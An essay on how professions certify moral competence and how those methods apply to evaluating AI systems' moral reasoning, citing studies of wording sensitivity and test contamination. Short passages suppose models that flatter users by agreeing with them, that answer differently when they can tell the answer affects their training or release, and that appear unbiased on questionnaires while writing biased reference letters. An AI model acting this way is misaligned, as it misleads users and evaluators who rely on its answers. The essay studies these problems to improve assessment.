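# How human institutions assess moral competence, and what transfers to AI evaluation

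## Four institutions that judge moral competence

Societies hand many moral decisions to particular people. A doctor decides how much to tell a frightened patient, a lawyer looks after other people's money and secrets, and a judge can send a defendant to prison. Institutions check more than technical skill before trusting these people. Medical schools examine students on ethics. Bar examiners, who control entry to the legal profession in the United States, look into applicants' honesty. The bodies that select judges ask about integrity and temperament. Many hospitals also keep an ethics committee for cases where staff and families disagree about the right course.

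None of these institutions has a settled account of what makes an act right. Some moral philosophers hold that only outcomes count, others that certain duties bind whatever the outcome, and others start from the character of a good person. Teachers of medical ethics encounter this disagreement in their work. In *A survey and critical analysis of the teaching of medical ethics*, Deckers (2022) put open questions to people who teach the subject in British medical schools, and one of the 23 who replied had colleagues who thought it "a fluffy subject with no right or wrong answers". Those schools must still decide which students are fit to practise. How they and the other institutions make such judgements, and how well, now also matters in practice to developers of AI systems, because people ask these systems for moral advice and let them act on their behalf.

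### Who judges whom

In medicine the candidate is a student or new doctor, and the assessors are medical schools, examination boards and a regulator. Britain's regulator, the General Medical Council, requires a licensing assessment with two parts, a test of applied knowledge and an assessment of clinical and professional skills. The council's *About the MLA content map* says that students must pass it to graduate, and that its purpose is to establish that they have reached a threshold for safe practice. A pass therefore certifies that a doctor is good enough, not excellent. Ethics is a small part of the assessment. The council's *Domain 2*, which lists the professional knowledge for assessments from September 2026, includes medical ethics and law alongside specialisms such as histopathology and microbiology. The ethics and law content consists of the law and the duties in the council's own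 code, *Good medical practice*. Ethics has a similarly small share in the United States. USMLE's *Step 2 CK Exam Content*, the outline for one of the country's medical licensing papers, gives 10 to 15 per cent of the questions to a group of topics that includes legal and ethical issues, professionalism and patient safety. That is fewer than 50 questions on a paper of at most 318. Failing the wrong student wastes years of training, while passing the wrong one exposes patients to harm, and the regulator can suspend or strike off the doctor only after something has come to light.

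Every US jurisdiction investigates the character of applicants to the bar, as the National Conference of Bar Examiners' *NCBE Publishes Updated Standard Character Report Application* (2026) confirms. This character and fitness review examines applicants' past conduct and how honestly they report it. Under the Massachusetts Board of Bar Examiners' *Board of Bar Examiners Rule V* (2009), crimes, academic cheating, neglected debts and false statements all prompt further questions, and hiding a material fact is itself evidence of bad character unless the applicant can rebut it. At a formal hearing, the applicant must prove good character by "clear and convincing evidence", a standard well above "more likely than not". Few applicants reach a hearing. In *A Higher Bar* (2018), published in Harvard Law School's The Practice, the board's executive director said that staff follow up on nearly half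 of some 2,000 applications a year, usually to request clarification, and that about 15 lead to an interview. If the examiners admit a dishonest lawyer, clients may lose money or a case before a court disbars the lawyer. Examiners can also wrongly reject an applicant. In 1953 New Mexico's examiners turned away Rudolph Schware, who had once belonged to the Communist Party, and the US Supreme Court later reversed their decision.

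Judicial selection varies more from country to country. In England and Wales, an independent Judicial Appointments Commission runs competitions for most posts. *Appointment on merit*, which Cross wrote as one of its commissioners, describes three stages: a written application, shortlisting by assessors who do not see names, and a selection day with a structured interview and usually a role-play or a set of situational questions. Assessors grade the evidence on a four-point scale from outstanding to insufficient. According to the commission's *The judicial appointments system*, each panel has a judicial member and at least one member from outside the law, who normally chairs it. The commission also checks candidates' records with the tax authority, the criminal records office and the professional regulators. It then makes a recommendation to a senior office-holder, such as the Lord Chancellor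 or the Lady Chief Justice, who decides.

The president nominates US federal judges and the Senate confirms them. The American Bar Association adds an advisory rating based largely on what a nominee's colleagues think. Bay (2025), then the association's president, described forty or more confidential interviews per nominee, covering integrity, professional competence and judicial temperament. He was writing to the Attorney General to protest that the Justice Department had just cut the association's access to nominees and their bar records. The association has continued to issue ratings. *ABA Rates Montana Judicial Pick 'Not Qualified'* (Bublé, 2026) reported the first majority "not qualified" rating of the second Trump administration.

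A bad judicial appointment is hard to undo. US federal judges hold office for life, and the Federal Bar Association's *When Federal Judges Are Impeached* counts 15 impeachments and eight removals in American history. Some places monitor sitting judges more closely. The Alaska Judicial Council (2026) evaluates them on integrity, fairness and temperament, among other things, before voters decide whether to keep them. England and Wales has a standing complaints office. Lammy (2026) told Parliament in *Judicial Conduct Investigations Office* that it received 3,279 complaints in a year about a judiciary of roughly 20,000.

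Ethics committees differ from the other three because they judge cases. A typical hospital committee includes doctors, nurses, a chaplain or social worker, perhaps a lawyer, and someone from outside the hospital. A clinical team or a family might ask it whether to keep a patient on a ventilator when relatives cannot agree. The members read the record, talk to the people involved and make a recommendation, which the treating doctor is usually free to reject. (Research ethics committees, which review proposed studies, are a separate institution and can refuse approval.) Bad advice harms the patient, and often no later event shows the committee its mistake. This procedure does not test the members themselves, so the field has had to address separately who is competent to advise. In the United States, its professional society, the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, has drawn up a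 list of competencies and now certifies individual consultants by examination.

| Institution | Evidence used | Assessor | Standard | Removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical licensing | Written questions, practical assessments, supervised training | Medical schools, examination boards, regulator | Threshold for safe practice; the profession's code | Regulator can suspend or strike off |
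| Bar character review | Questionnaire, official records, references; a few interviews and hearings | Board of examiners, under a court | Current honesty and fitness, which the applicant must show | Court can suspend or disbar |
| Judicial selection | Applications, interviews, role-play, colleagues' opinions, background checks | Panel or bar committee advises; political or judicial office-holders decide | Merit and good character; integrity, competence, temperament | Difficult; for US federal judges, impeachment |
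| Ethics committee | Medical record, conversations with patient, family and staff | The committee, which assesses the case | Law, hospital policy, widely shared principles | No licence at stake; hospital can replace members |

### Right answers and right reasons

Suppose an examiner asks two medical students whether to tell a patient that a nurse gave her the wrong dose of a drug. Both answer yes. The first thinks the patient needs to know to decide about further treatment, and that she has a right to the truth about her own body. The second thinks the mistake will come out anyway because the prescribing software has logged the dose. The two students earn the same mark if the examiner grades only their answers, but they would behave differently on a ward where the software was down.

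Moral performance means producing morally appropriate answers or actions, for whatever reason. Moral competence is the capacity to produce them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Both students performed well, but the second lacked competence, at least on this question. The difference matters to a licensing body because an examiner sees a candidate handle a few dozen cases at most, while the candidate will later meet thousands that no examiner chose. A candidate who responds to the patient's interests has a reason to act well in unfamiliar cases too, whereas one who responds to the software has a reason to do so only where there is software.

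Asking the students for reasons doesn't reliably tell them apart, because the second student can learn to recite what the first believes. Assessors get around this partly by assuming that a person who answers well and explains the answer well has the understanding and concern that usually lie behind such answers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls that inference problematic for language models, since a successful answer doesn't show that the model has that understanding or concern.

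Writers on AI do not all use the word in the same sense. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. The second student would meet that definition as long as the software kept working. But the paper also criticizes existing tests for rewarding prediction of the verdict and neglecting the reasoning, so the disagreement may be more about wording than aim.

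### What makes an assessment good

Psychologists who study tests use "reliability" to mean how consistent a score would be with other cases, other assessors or on another day. If a learner driver passes with one examiner but would have failed with another on the same streets, the test is unreliable, and the result depends as much on the choice of examiner as on the driving.

Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score. An extremely reliable quiz on road signs is good evidence that a learner knows the signs but weak evidence that the learner will drive safely, so it can be valid for one purpose and poor for another. Similarly, a high mark on an ethics exam may show that a candidate knows the professional code without showing what the candidate would do when nobody is watching.

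Predictive validity is how well an assessment forecasts later conduct. To measure it, a researcher needs scores from the time of admission and a record of how the candidates later behaved. That record is hard to get because complaints and disciplinary findings capture only the misconduct that somebody noticed and pursued. An applicant who never became a lawyer has no record of conduct as one, so examiners seldom learn whom they refused by mistake.

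The last term, the base rate, is how common an outcome is among all candidates. Serious misconduct is rare, which makes it much harder to predict than intuition suggests. According to a study of lawyers admitted in Connecticut around 1990, cited in The Practice, even if a warning sign such as a defaulted student loan doubled the risk of later discipline, the risk would still be only 5 per cent. A board that refused a hundred such applicants would turn away about 95 who would never have faced discipline in order to stop five who would. A low base rate can also make a lax board look good. If the ordinary risk is about 2.5 per cent, a board that admitted everyone without opening a file would be right about 97 times in a hundred.

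### AI systems as candidates

People already treat AI systems as moral advisers. Joshua May is a philosopher who helped scientists at Google DeepMind and elsewhere write a roadmap for testing moral competence in language models. He told UAB Reporter (2026) that in recent studies many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to human reasoning, and even to the *New York Times*'s Ethicist column. That finding is about performance, and May does not think current systems have moral competence, though he allows that future ones might. He wants the question settled before anyone relies on a model for tasks such as allocating organs for transplant.

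Companies also deploy AI systems as agents, which carry out tasks through software with little supervision, so a wrong verdict can have consequences without a person acting on it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine leading models in three simulated jobs of this kind. In one, the agent monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. It has instructions to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will let the chemicals spread. The researchers counted neither waiting nor acting without review as wrong. They wrote each scenario in five wordings, with the same numbers and morally relevant facts, and ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of severity. Rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points.

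That is a failure of reliability as defined above, because two testers who chose different wordings could have reported nearly opposite results. It also counts against competence, because the model's answers changed while the morally relevant facts stayed the same. The 99 points are the worst case, but none of the nine models behaved coherently across all three jobs, and doing well in one did not predict doing well in another. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) had already found that models' answers to moral dilemmas could change when the options were relabelled from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

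Other evidence is more favourable. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), leading models wrote marking guides for the analysis of moral cases. Their guides covered 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in human-written guides and contained at least 2.26 times as many distinct considerations. This is good evidence that the models identify what is morally relevant, and some earlier studies seem to have underestimated them. It is compatible with the results on rewording, since a model can list every relevant consideration and still change its decision when the case is phrased differently.

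Assessors of AI must also decide what counts as the candidate, a difficulty with no close parallel among doctors or judges. Libert and colleagues found that changing only a model's "temperature" setting, which controls how much randomness goes into its replies, could shift the rate of violations by up to 48 percentage points. The same model may therefore need two assessments if it is used in two products with different settings and instructions.

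## Certifying moral competence without an agreed moral theory

Anyone assessing the moral competence of a doctor or an AI system needs some ground for calling a moral judgement good. An examiner testing whether a student can read X-rays can compare the student's readings with a radiologist's, and an operation or a later scan will often show who was right. Moral judgements can't be checked against later evidence of this kind. Some philosophers have concluded that the people who need a moral expert could never identify one.

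### The credentials problem

Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, calls the difficulty of certifying moral experts the credentials problem. He takes the name from the philosopher Scott LaBarge, who argued in 2007 that the problem might be insurmountable. According to the argument, an assessor must check a person's moral judgements to certify them as an expert, and only an assessor who already knows the right answers can do so. But such an assessor has no need of an expert. For example, a family that cannot decide about a relative's feeding tube cannot tell a wise adviser from a confident fool.

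The argument is about whether we can recognize moral experts, so they might exist even if it is sound. Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, thinks on other grounds that philosophers lack moral expertise, but he rejects this argument as a reason to doubt that they have it. Most philosophers believe that moral expertise exists. Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce, in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, cite a survey of more than four thousand philosophers in which almost half said that philosophers have both better analytical skills and better knowledge of what is right on particular occasions, although the respondents were rating their own profession.

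In other fields, certifying an expert does not seem to require checking the expert's judgements. Someone choosing a heart surgeon looks at qualifications, reputation and past results, and perhaps asks whether other surgeons agree with the advice. Bina and colleagues hold that these indirect signs work badly in ethics because they presuppose agreement on how to measure reliability. Surgeons' results can be judged because nearly everyone counts survival as success. But a priest and a secular philosopher can each have long training, a fine reputation and the support of their colleagues, and still give a pregnant teenager opposite advice. She can learn from these signs that each adviser is respected within some group, but she still has to decide which group to trust.

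A doctorate in ethics is evidence that its holder can explain moral theories, but Watson and Guidry-Grimes (2018), in *Moral Expertise*, point out that such a person may be poor at advising on a real ward, where the facts are incomplete and nobody can simplify the case by assumption. Moral knowledge doesn't guarantee honesty either. They repeat the philosopher Julia Driver's example that Satan might well have superior moral knowledge, but it would be unwise to take his advice. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay beliefs in moral expertise*, found that laypeople expect a moral expert to be moral as well as to know what is moral, and that they separate the two less sharply than they do for medical experts.

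One group of indirect marks is more reliable. A layperson can notice that an adviser gives contradictory advice, cannot explain why she treats two similar cases differently, or has no answer to an elementary objection. Cholbi calls the absence of such faults "theoretical virtues", and regards an adviser's inability to give any theoretical account of her advice as a red flag. He admits that supporters of rival theories can have these virtues to the same degree, so the check exposes some bad advisers but doesn't identify the right one. It is still usable. The AI agents in Libert and colleagues' simulated jobs, for example, changed their actions when only the wording changed. An assessor could see that they would fail the check without knowing whether they should have acted or waited.

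The second premise, that only someone who already knows the answers can check them, is plausible for hard cases but wrong for easy ones. Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, observes that anyone who has the concept of kindness knows it is kind to help an old lady across the street. An ordinary observer can therefore notice who does such things most reliably, and can reasonably trust that person on less obvious questions of kindness, because the same considerations apply. Sreenivasan does not extend this trust from one virtue to another, and he leaves open how anyone could identify an expert on what is right all things considered. Jones and Schroeter (2012), in *Moral expertise*, likewise describe moral expertise as typically made up of several abilities and limited to particular domains. A limit to particular domains suits institutions, which certify people for particular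 jobs. But the hard decisions in those jobs often set one virtue against another, as when honesty would be cruel, and being reliably kind is not enough to settle them.

Another check might be how people fare after taking the advice. Suppose a man makes peace with his brother on a neighbour's advice, nothing else important changes, and both households become happier. This is some evidence that the advice was right, and if the neighbour's advice regularly turns out this way, the best explanation may be that she has moral knowledge. An observer needs some moral judgement to count the change as an improvement, but much less than the neighbour needed to give the advice. However, right advice sometimes leaves people worse off. An accountant who follows a friend's right advice to report a fraud may lose her job. In other cases the person affected cannot report whether the decision was good, as when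 a patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment.

The last premise, that someone able to check moral judgements needs no expert, is the weakest when the assessor is an institution. Checking a judgement is often easier than reaching it. A doctor may be unable to see what to do until a colleague explains it, and then see clearly why it is right. Sreenivasan notes that some philosophers call this taking advice, and reserve "deference" for accepting a judgement simply because the adviser is reliable. An institution also certifies people for the benefit of others. An examiner who could answer every question in the ethics paper still cannot be on every ward at all hours. Similarly, an AI developer's staff could judge any one conversation but not several million.

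This reply raises the same problem for the assessors. Patients can rely on the examiner's certificate only if somebody had good reason to trust the examiner. In practice, each generation of a profession chooses the next generation's examiners, so an error that the whole profession shares can survive every one of these checks.

Cholbi's 2018 paper adds a requirement that would make certification even harder. He argues that a moral expert must know the correct or best moral theory and use it to explain her advice, so if utilitarianism is correct, the expert must be a utilitarian. Cholbi is responding to Dien Ho, who had pointed out that physics has experts even though its two fundamental theories, quantum mechanics and general relativity, are incompatible. Cholbi replies that physicists can disagree about theory without harm where their theories predict the same observations, but people turn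 to moral experts when the moral equivalent of the observations is in dispute. He adds that people may accept a physical theory just because it predicts well, but they expect a moral theory to explain why an act is right.

If Cholbi is right, no institution can certify a moral expert without first choosing a theory. This is not a serious problem for medical schools, because they aim to certify something less than expertise in his sense. Cholbi thinks that nearly everyone knows the basic presumptions against deceiving and harming people and in favour of keeping promises, and that theory becomes necessary only where this common knowledge is not enough. He also distinguishes how people discover that a theory is correct from what the theory justifies. Even if the theory is what makes particular judgements right, people may discover it by starting from judgements they already trust, but they then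 need a way to decide whose judgements to trust.

### Rawls's competent judges

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), the American philosopher John Rawls asked whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between conflicting interests. He began by describing the people whose moral judgements deserve attention. In his account, a competent moral judge has four characteristics to a sufficient degree.

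Rawls's first requirement for a competent moral judge is intelligence, though no more than the normal amount, since he assumed that moral insight is not reserved for the brilliant. The judge must also know the facts of the case and what an average intelligent person knows about the world and the consequences of common actions. The third requirement is reasonableness. A reasonable person forms beliefs by ordinary standards of evidence, looks for reasons for and against each option, is willing to reconsider given new evidence or arguments, and tries to know her own prejudices and allow for them without treating them as irresistible.

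Rawls's fourth mark is sympathetic knowledge of human interests. A judge gains it partly from having enjoyed the goods at stake herself. Nobody can experience everything, so she must also be able to imagine what an unfamiliar interest means to the people who have it, without judging it by her own preferences. She must then consider all the conflicting interests together and give each the care she would give it "if that interest were [her] own".

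Rawls deliberately left verdicts and principles out of these marks. He wanted to argue that certain principles are reasonable partly because the decisions of competent judges fit them. If he had defined competent judges as people who apply those principles, the argument would have been circular. Similarly, a licensing board that certifies only doctors who agree with its code of ethics cannot later cite their agreement as evidence that the code is right.

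Rawls chose characteristics that help people find things out in any field and that people of every race and class can have. He contrasted his approach with ideologies, which reserve knowledge of justice for members of some group. New Mexico's bar examiners came close to the opposite error, treating group membership as disqualifying, when they counted Rudolph Schware's former party membership against him.

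Competent judges still make some judgements when they are frightened, hurried or bribed. Rawls therefore set seven conditions that a judgement must meet before it counts as what he called a considered judgement:

1. The judge is immune from the foreseeable consequences of the decision, such as punishment for deciding one way.
2. The judge does not stand to gain personally from it.
3. The case involves an actual conflict of interests. Hypothetical cases do not count, and preferably the case is fairly easy and of a kind that comes up in ordinary life.
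4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side.
5. The judge feels certain of the decision.
6. The judgement is stable, which means that competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way.
7. The judge did not reach it by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

The conditions about punishment and gain keep out fear and partiality. Stability is there because it seems unreasonable to have confidence in a judgement when competent people disagree about it. If a third of them decide one way, a third the other way and the rest do not know, then none of their judgements counts. The last condition again prevents circularity, since nobody can honestly test a principle on decisions that people made by applying it. (A judge may still use a common-sense rule, such as that people should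 keep their promises.)

Rawls then looked for principles that would yield these same judgements, case by case, if a competent person applied them. Principles that pass this test gain further support if competent judges come to accept them after open discussion and if they resolve cases that had been puzzling. They gain more support if the judges come to feel that a judgement was mistaken when it conflicts with a principle. Because the theory comes at the end of the procedure, the choice of judges does not depend on it.

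This largely answers the credentials problem, because an assessor can check most of the marks without knowing the right verdict. Two difficulties remain. First, to decide whether a candidate has considered every interest in a case, the assessor has to know which interests there are. Someone who believes that an embryo has interests will grade the same discussion of abortion differently from someone who denies it, so the assessment still depends on a disputed moral question. Second, the claim that these habits of mind lead to fair decisions is an assumption. Rawls could say that people generally believe it, but he could not confirm it by counting correct verdicts.

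Rawls designed his seven conditions to find evidence about which principles are sound, while an examiner wants evidence about a candidate. If examiners applied these conditions, they would have to exclude almost every ethics examination, because the patients are usually invented and the student gains by passing. An examination can still show that a student recognises a conflict of interests, but it is weaker evidence of how the student would decide one, for the same reasons that led Rawls to exclude such judgements.

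Later philosophers have kept the general approach. Bina and colleagues describe a "neo-Rawlsian" list by Schaefer and Savulescu, who ask for logical competence, understanding of moral concepts, competence with empirical facts, openness to revising one's opinions, empathic understanding and the avoidance of bias. Their example of logical competence is a voter who thinks that all corrupt politicians should be punished, that her favourite politician is mildly corrupt, and that he should go free. She has to give up one of these beliefs, and an assessor can tell her so without having a view on which one. Bina and colleagues think that such lists are fairly easy to turn into assessments and training. However, meeting the criteria on a list that takes no position on moral truth does not show that someone *knows* better than others, at least in the usual sense of "know".

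### Minimum standards and rankings

Institutions can accept that drawback if they claim only to keep out clear failures. The General Medical Council's threshold for safe practice is meant to exclude unsafe doctors, not to identify the wisest doctor in the year. Applying a minimum standard to ten candidates takes ten decisions, most of them easy, whereas ranking them means comparing 45 pairs, many of them close.

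Ranking candidates also requires more moral agreement than applying a minimum standard. To recognise a clear failure, assessors must agree about cases such as a doctor selling a patient's records, which a Kantian, a utilitarian and a Catholic priest will all object to. To rank the remaining candidates, they would have to agree about cases that divide thoughtful people. Sreenivasan's point about easy cases therefore supports a minimum standard much more directly than it supports a ranking.

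People above the pass mark may still differ in moral competence. *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* argues that better understanding of moral problems brings better judgement, other things being equal, and so rejects the view that philosophers understand these problems better than other people but judge them no better. If the paper is right, a pass mark discards information about how well people judge. Some institutions need to grade candidates as well as pass them. The Judicial Appointments Commission, for example, may have several candidates of good character for one vacancy, though it can do much of the grading on legal and practical skills.

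A case described by Watson and Guidry-Grimes shows the uses and limits of a minimum standard. A 60-year-old woman on dialysis asks to stop, which would lead to her death. It is unclear whether she can make this decision, she has nobody to make it for her, and dialysis would probably keep her stable for years. Her physician thinks stopping amounts to suicide and refuses her request. He gives her a drug for her agitation before the next session, but she still physically resists.

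Suppose two candidates for a post as an ethics consultant look into this case. Both read the record, talk to the patient and the nurses, and consult a psychiatrist, who cannot settle whether the patient is capable of deciding. One candidate would stop the dialysis, because the patient has been consistent and forcing treatment on her for years would be cruel. The other would continue for now, because the hospital can later reverse that decision but not a death. Each can state the other's case fairly and answer the obvious objections. An assessor using Rawls's marks would have no reason to fail either of them. Both would also meet a minimum standard, while a third candidate who suggests a larger dose of the drug without asking why the patient wants to stop would not. If the first two have reasoned equally well, an assessor could rank one above the other only by deciding the case.

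If both consultants pass, the patient's life may depend on who is on duty. Rawls does not help here, because when competent judges are split, there is no considered judgement to follow. Even after certifying both, the hospital needs another procedure, such as a second opinion or an application to a court.

The minimum standard is not morally neutral either. An assessor who shared the physician's view of suicide might clearly fail the candidate who would stop the dialysis. Professions usually avoid this by basing the minimum on the law and a published code, much as examination boards set their answer keys by expert agreement. This makes the standard public and predictable, but only as good as the agreement behind it.

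### Rawls's marks applied to an AI system

Rawls was writing about people, but he defined competence by characteristics rather than group membership, so it is fair to ask how well an AI system would meet his criteria. Intelligence is the easiest criterion to meet, because he set it at the normal human level and leading models now exceed that on most of the reasoning tests that people use.

The knowledge requirement covers both the world in general and the facts of the particular case. Models have far more general knowledge than the average intelligent person, but an AI adviser often has only one user's account of the case. A woman who asks whether she should stop speaking to her sister will describe the quarrel from her own side. A hospital ethics committee can talk to the other people involved, but a chatbot usually cannot, so its answer also fails Rawls's condition that everyone concerned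 should have had a chance to speak. This is a limit of the product more than of the model, because the same model might meet the requirement if it had access to the records and the relatives.

The evidence on reasonableness is mixed. Models are good at finding reasons for and against, as the marking guides described earlier suggest. Rawls also wanted a judge who reconsiders in the light of evidence and argument, so an assessor has to distinguish a model that is open to reasons from one that is merely pliable. A model that changes its verdict because the options have new labels, as Oh and Demberg found, has received no new reason. The assessor could test for openness by giving a model a good objection in one conversation and mere insistence in another, and seeing whether only the objection changes its verdict. To test whether a model knows its own biases, the assessor could ask it to predict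 how rewording a case will affect its answer, then reword the case and compare. The assessor would give no credit for a fluent general description of bias in language models.

Sympathetic knowledge is the hardest mark to apply, because Rawls's first test for it is direct experience. A language model has never been hungry, feared an operation or sat with a dying parent, though it has learned from an enormous number of accounts by people who have. Rawls would probably have counted that learning as ordinary knowledge, which he expressly distinguished from sympathetic knowledge. If "direct experience" means having had the goods in question in one's own life, current models have little or none, unless they have experiences of some sort that nobody yet knows how to establish.

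That may not disqualify them. Rawls treated direct experience as *evidence* of sympathetic knowledge, and allowed imagination to stand in where experience was missing. A male obstetrician has never given birth, but his patients usually accept this if he understands what they are going through. He can, however, draw on pain and fear from his own life, whereas a model may have no experience of its own to draw on. Whether imagination can work without any such experience is an open question, but assessors can still measure a model's accuracy. Researchers could ask dialysis patients what matters most to them about continuing or stopping, ask the model to predict their answers, and compare its predictions with those of doctors and of other patients.

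Accurately predicting what matters to people does not show care for them, since a skilled confidence trickster can do it too. Rawls required the judge to treat each interest as if it were her own, and it is unclear what this would mean for a candidate that may have no interests. Such a candidate would at least lack the usual human temptation to favour itself. An assessor could look for the behaviour that equal care should produce, for instance by swapping the roles in a dispute so that the user is the landlord instead of the tenant, and checking whether the model still examines both sides as thoroughly.

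Rawls also requires that the judge be immune from the consequences of the judgement. This condition concerns what will happen to the judge as a result of the current decision, and Rawls did not exclude people whose parents had rewarded honesty. A language model therefore does not fail the condition merely because its developers trained it by scoring its answers and making highly scored answers more likely. When a model answers an ordinary user and nobody uses the conversation for further training, the answer has no consequences for the model, which then meets the condition better than most human judges do. When the answer will feed into training, or will decide whether the developer releases the model, it does have consequences for the model. If the model can tell that this is so, its answer resembles that of a judge who knows that the decision could affect their own appointment.

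Training could also leave a model partial even when its answers have no consequences for it. If human raters preferred answers that agreed with them, the model may have learned to agree, and it will go on agreeing when nobody is scoring it. The developer may also stand to gain from an answer even if the model does not, as when an assistant advises a lonely customer on whether to cancel their subscription to it. Rawls's reason for the condition, to keep fear and partiality out of the judgement, applies in both situations. An assessor can test for both kinds of partiality by keeping the facts of a case fixed while changing which answer the user or the developer would prefer.

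The remaining conditions matter mainly to people who want to use a model's verdicts as evidence about morality. If a developer has trained or instructed a model to apply a written set of principles, its verdicts cannot support those principles. Agreement between copies of a model does not show stability in Rawls's sense, because the copies count as a single judge.

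## When a test made for humans measures the same thing in an AI system

An examiner who accepted all of Rawls's marks would still have to judge whether a candidate has them, using only some answers the candidate gave on a particular day. Deciding from those answers whether to grant a licence takes several inferences. An inference that is safe for a medical student may be unsafe for a language model, even if both give identical answers.

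### Kane's four inferences

The American testing theorist Michael Kane gave the best-known account of these steps. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), he says that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of the scores, not to the test. Anyone who relies on a score should therefore state the claims they base on it and check whether each one is plausible. Kane names four inferences that usually connect a performance to a decision: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision.

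Suppose a medical student takes a written ethics exam with twelve cases, and the examiner gives the answer to one of them, about a patient who received the wrong dose, seven marks out of ten. The scoring inference is that this mark reflects the quality of the answer, not its length or the examiner's mood. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for people who run medical simulations, lists evidence that supports this inference, such as care in wording the questions and in choosing and training the examiners.

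Generalization is the inference from the student's total on these twelve cases to the total they would have earned on another twelve of the same kind. It fails if the student happened to revise little except medical errors the night before. Examiners strengthen this inference by setting enough cases, spreading them across the syllabus and checking that different examiners agree. Generalization in this sense is the reliability described earlier.

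The third inference, extrapolation, goes from exam answers to conduct at work. The school concludes that a student who writes that the patient should know about the dose will tell her at the end of a long shift, with the nurse standing there. The last inference goes from expected conduct to a decision about who should practise. Even a perfect prediction doesn't settle that decision, so the school also needs a pass mark and some reason to think that enforcing it does more good than harm.

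We can extrapolate from a person's exam result partly because human abilities tend to occur together. A student who can explain why a patient should hear about a mistake can almost certainly also see that she is frightened, remember what he promised her yesterday, and notice a tenfold overdose on a chart without being prompted. The exam doesn't test these other abilities and doesn't need to, because practically everyone who can write the answers has them, and the examiners designed it to find differences among people who share them.

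### The same paper with an AI candidate

Even scoring, which looks like the safest of the four steps, can go wrong when a language model takes a test made for humans, because mark schemes anticipate human ways of answering. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to supply the missing premises or conclusions of well-known arguments in moral philosophy. Their score runs from 0 to 1, and falls both when a model omits correct claims and when it adds wrong ones. The models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, but much of this apparent weakness in moral reasoning came from misunderstanding the format. When the researchers told models how many premises each argument had, four of the models gained between 0.14 and 0.18 on those questions. Some of the other lost marks came from models that split a correct claim into two correct halves,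 for which the AI grader could award nothing.

Scoring can also make a model look better than it is. Oh and Demberg re-examined a study in which Takemoto asked models whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare and reported that their preferences were largely similar to people's. Oh and Demberg found that Takemoto's procedure distributed the characters unevenly between "Case 1" and "Case 2", so a model that merely favoured one label would appear to favour one kind of person. Takemoto's analysis also excluded replies in which a model declined to choose between two groups of victims, although Oh and Demberg consider declining a good response in principle.

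Generalization faces two threats that human examiners rarely worry about. The first is contamination, which means that the model saw the test cases, or discussions of them, in training. Developers train models on a large share of everything people have published, including ethics tests and commentary on the answers. Kierans's team found this effect when they removed the source passage from questions that asked for a conclusion. Scores barely fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by between 0.13 and 0.27, apparently because the models already knew the arguments and the passage only distracted them. Knowing the standard arguments has some value, as it does in a doctor, but it is poor evidence of how a model would handle an argument that nobody has yet written down. One defence is to build tests after training has finished. The revised *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on that model,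 clarifies which of its alignment tests OpenAI made that way.

The second threat is sensitivity to wording. Human answers also depend on how a question is framed, but people hardly notice how the options are labelled, so people who write examinations for humans don't check whether the labels affect the answers. When Oh and Demberg relabelled the options as "(A)" and "(B)" for LLaMA 2 7B, a small model from 2023, the model almost always chose (B) or gave no usable answer, and nearly all its apparent moral preferences reversed. Newer models are also sensitive to wording. In Libert and colleagues' simulated jobs, rewording alone shifted the results of eight of the nine models by more than 50 percentage points on at least one scenario.

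Two findings from these studies are more encouraging. Oh and Demberg found that models stayed accurate across rewordings when a case involved no real dilemma, which suggests that a minimum standard based on clear cases could be measured more reliably than a ranking based on hard ones. Libert and colleagues raised the stakes of their scenarios, for instance from a contained leak to one that would poison a nature reserve and a school. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario, the average decision either held roughly steady or moved fairly consistently in one direction as the stakes rose. The models were responding to something morally relevant, although their decisions also varied a great deal for irrelevant reasons.

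### From test answers to conduct

Extrapolation is where the difference between human and AI candidates matters most, because a model's abilities don't come in the human bundle. A model can write a better answer about the overdose than most students and still overlook the overdose in forty pages of notes. (Kilov and colleagues found something close to this when they buried the relevant facts of a case in irrelevant detail.)

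Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested whether a language model's questionnaire answers indicate how it will behave. They gave 17 models three established questionnaires, on sexism, racism and moral values, and then ordinary tasks in which the same attitudes might show. For sexism, the models rated statements such as "Women are too easily offended" and later wrote reference letters for men and women. For racism, they answered questions about race and later recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in being Black or white. For moral values, they advised on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to stand up to an authority figure.

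The questionnaires passed some of the usual checks. Most models answered reworded items about as consistently as 150 human volunteers did, and models that scored high on sexism tended to score high on racism, as people do. But across the models, questionnaire scores correlated weakly or negatively with behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but filled women's reference letters with praise for their warmth, a pattern that can count against female applicants. Earlier studies had found links between these questionnaires and behaviour in people.

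Jung and colleagues suggest that asking a model bluntly about women triggers the caution its developers trained into it, while asking it for a reference letter does not. Their sample was small, they used only one task per trait, and newer models have surpassed the ones they tested, so the exact correlations deserve little weight. Attitude questionnaires also differ from ethics examinations. The study is still a warning for examiners, because the tests passed several of the usual checks but failed the one that mattered for use, which was whether scores matched what the models did on the tasks.

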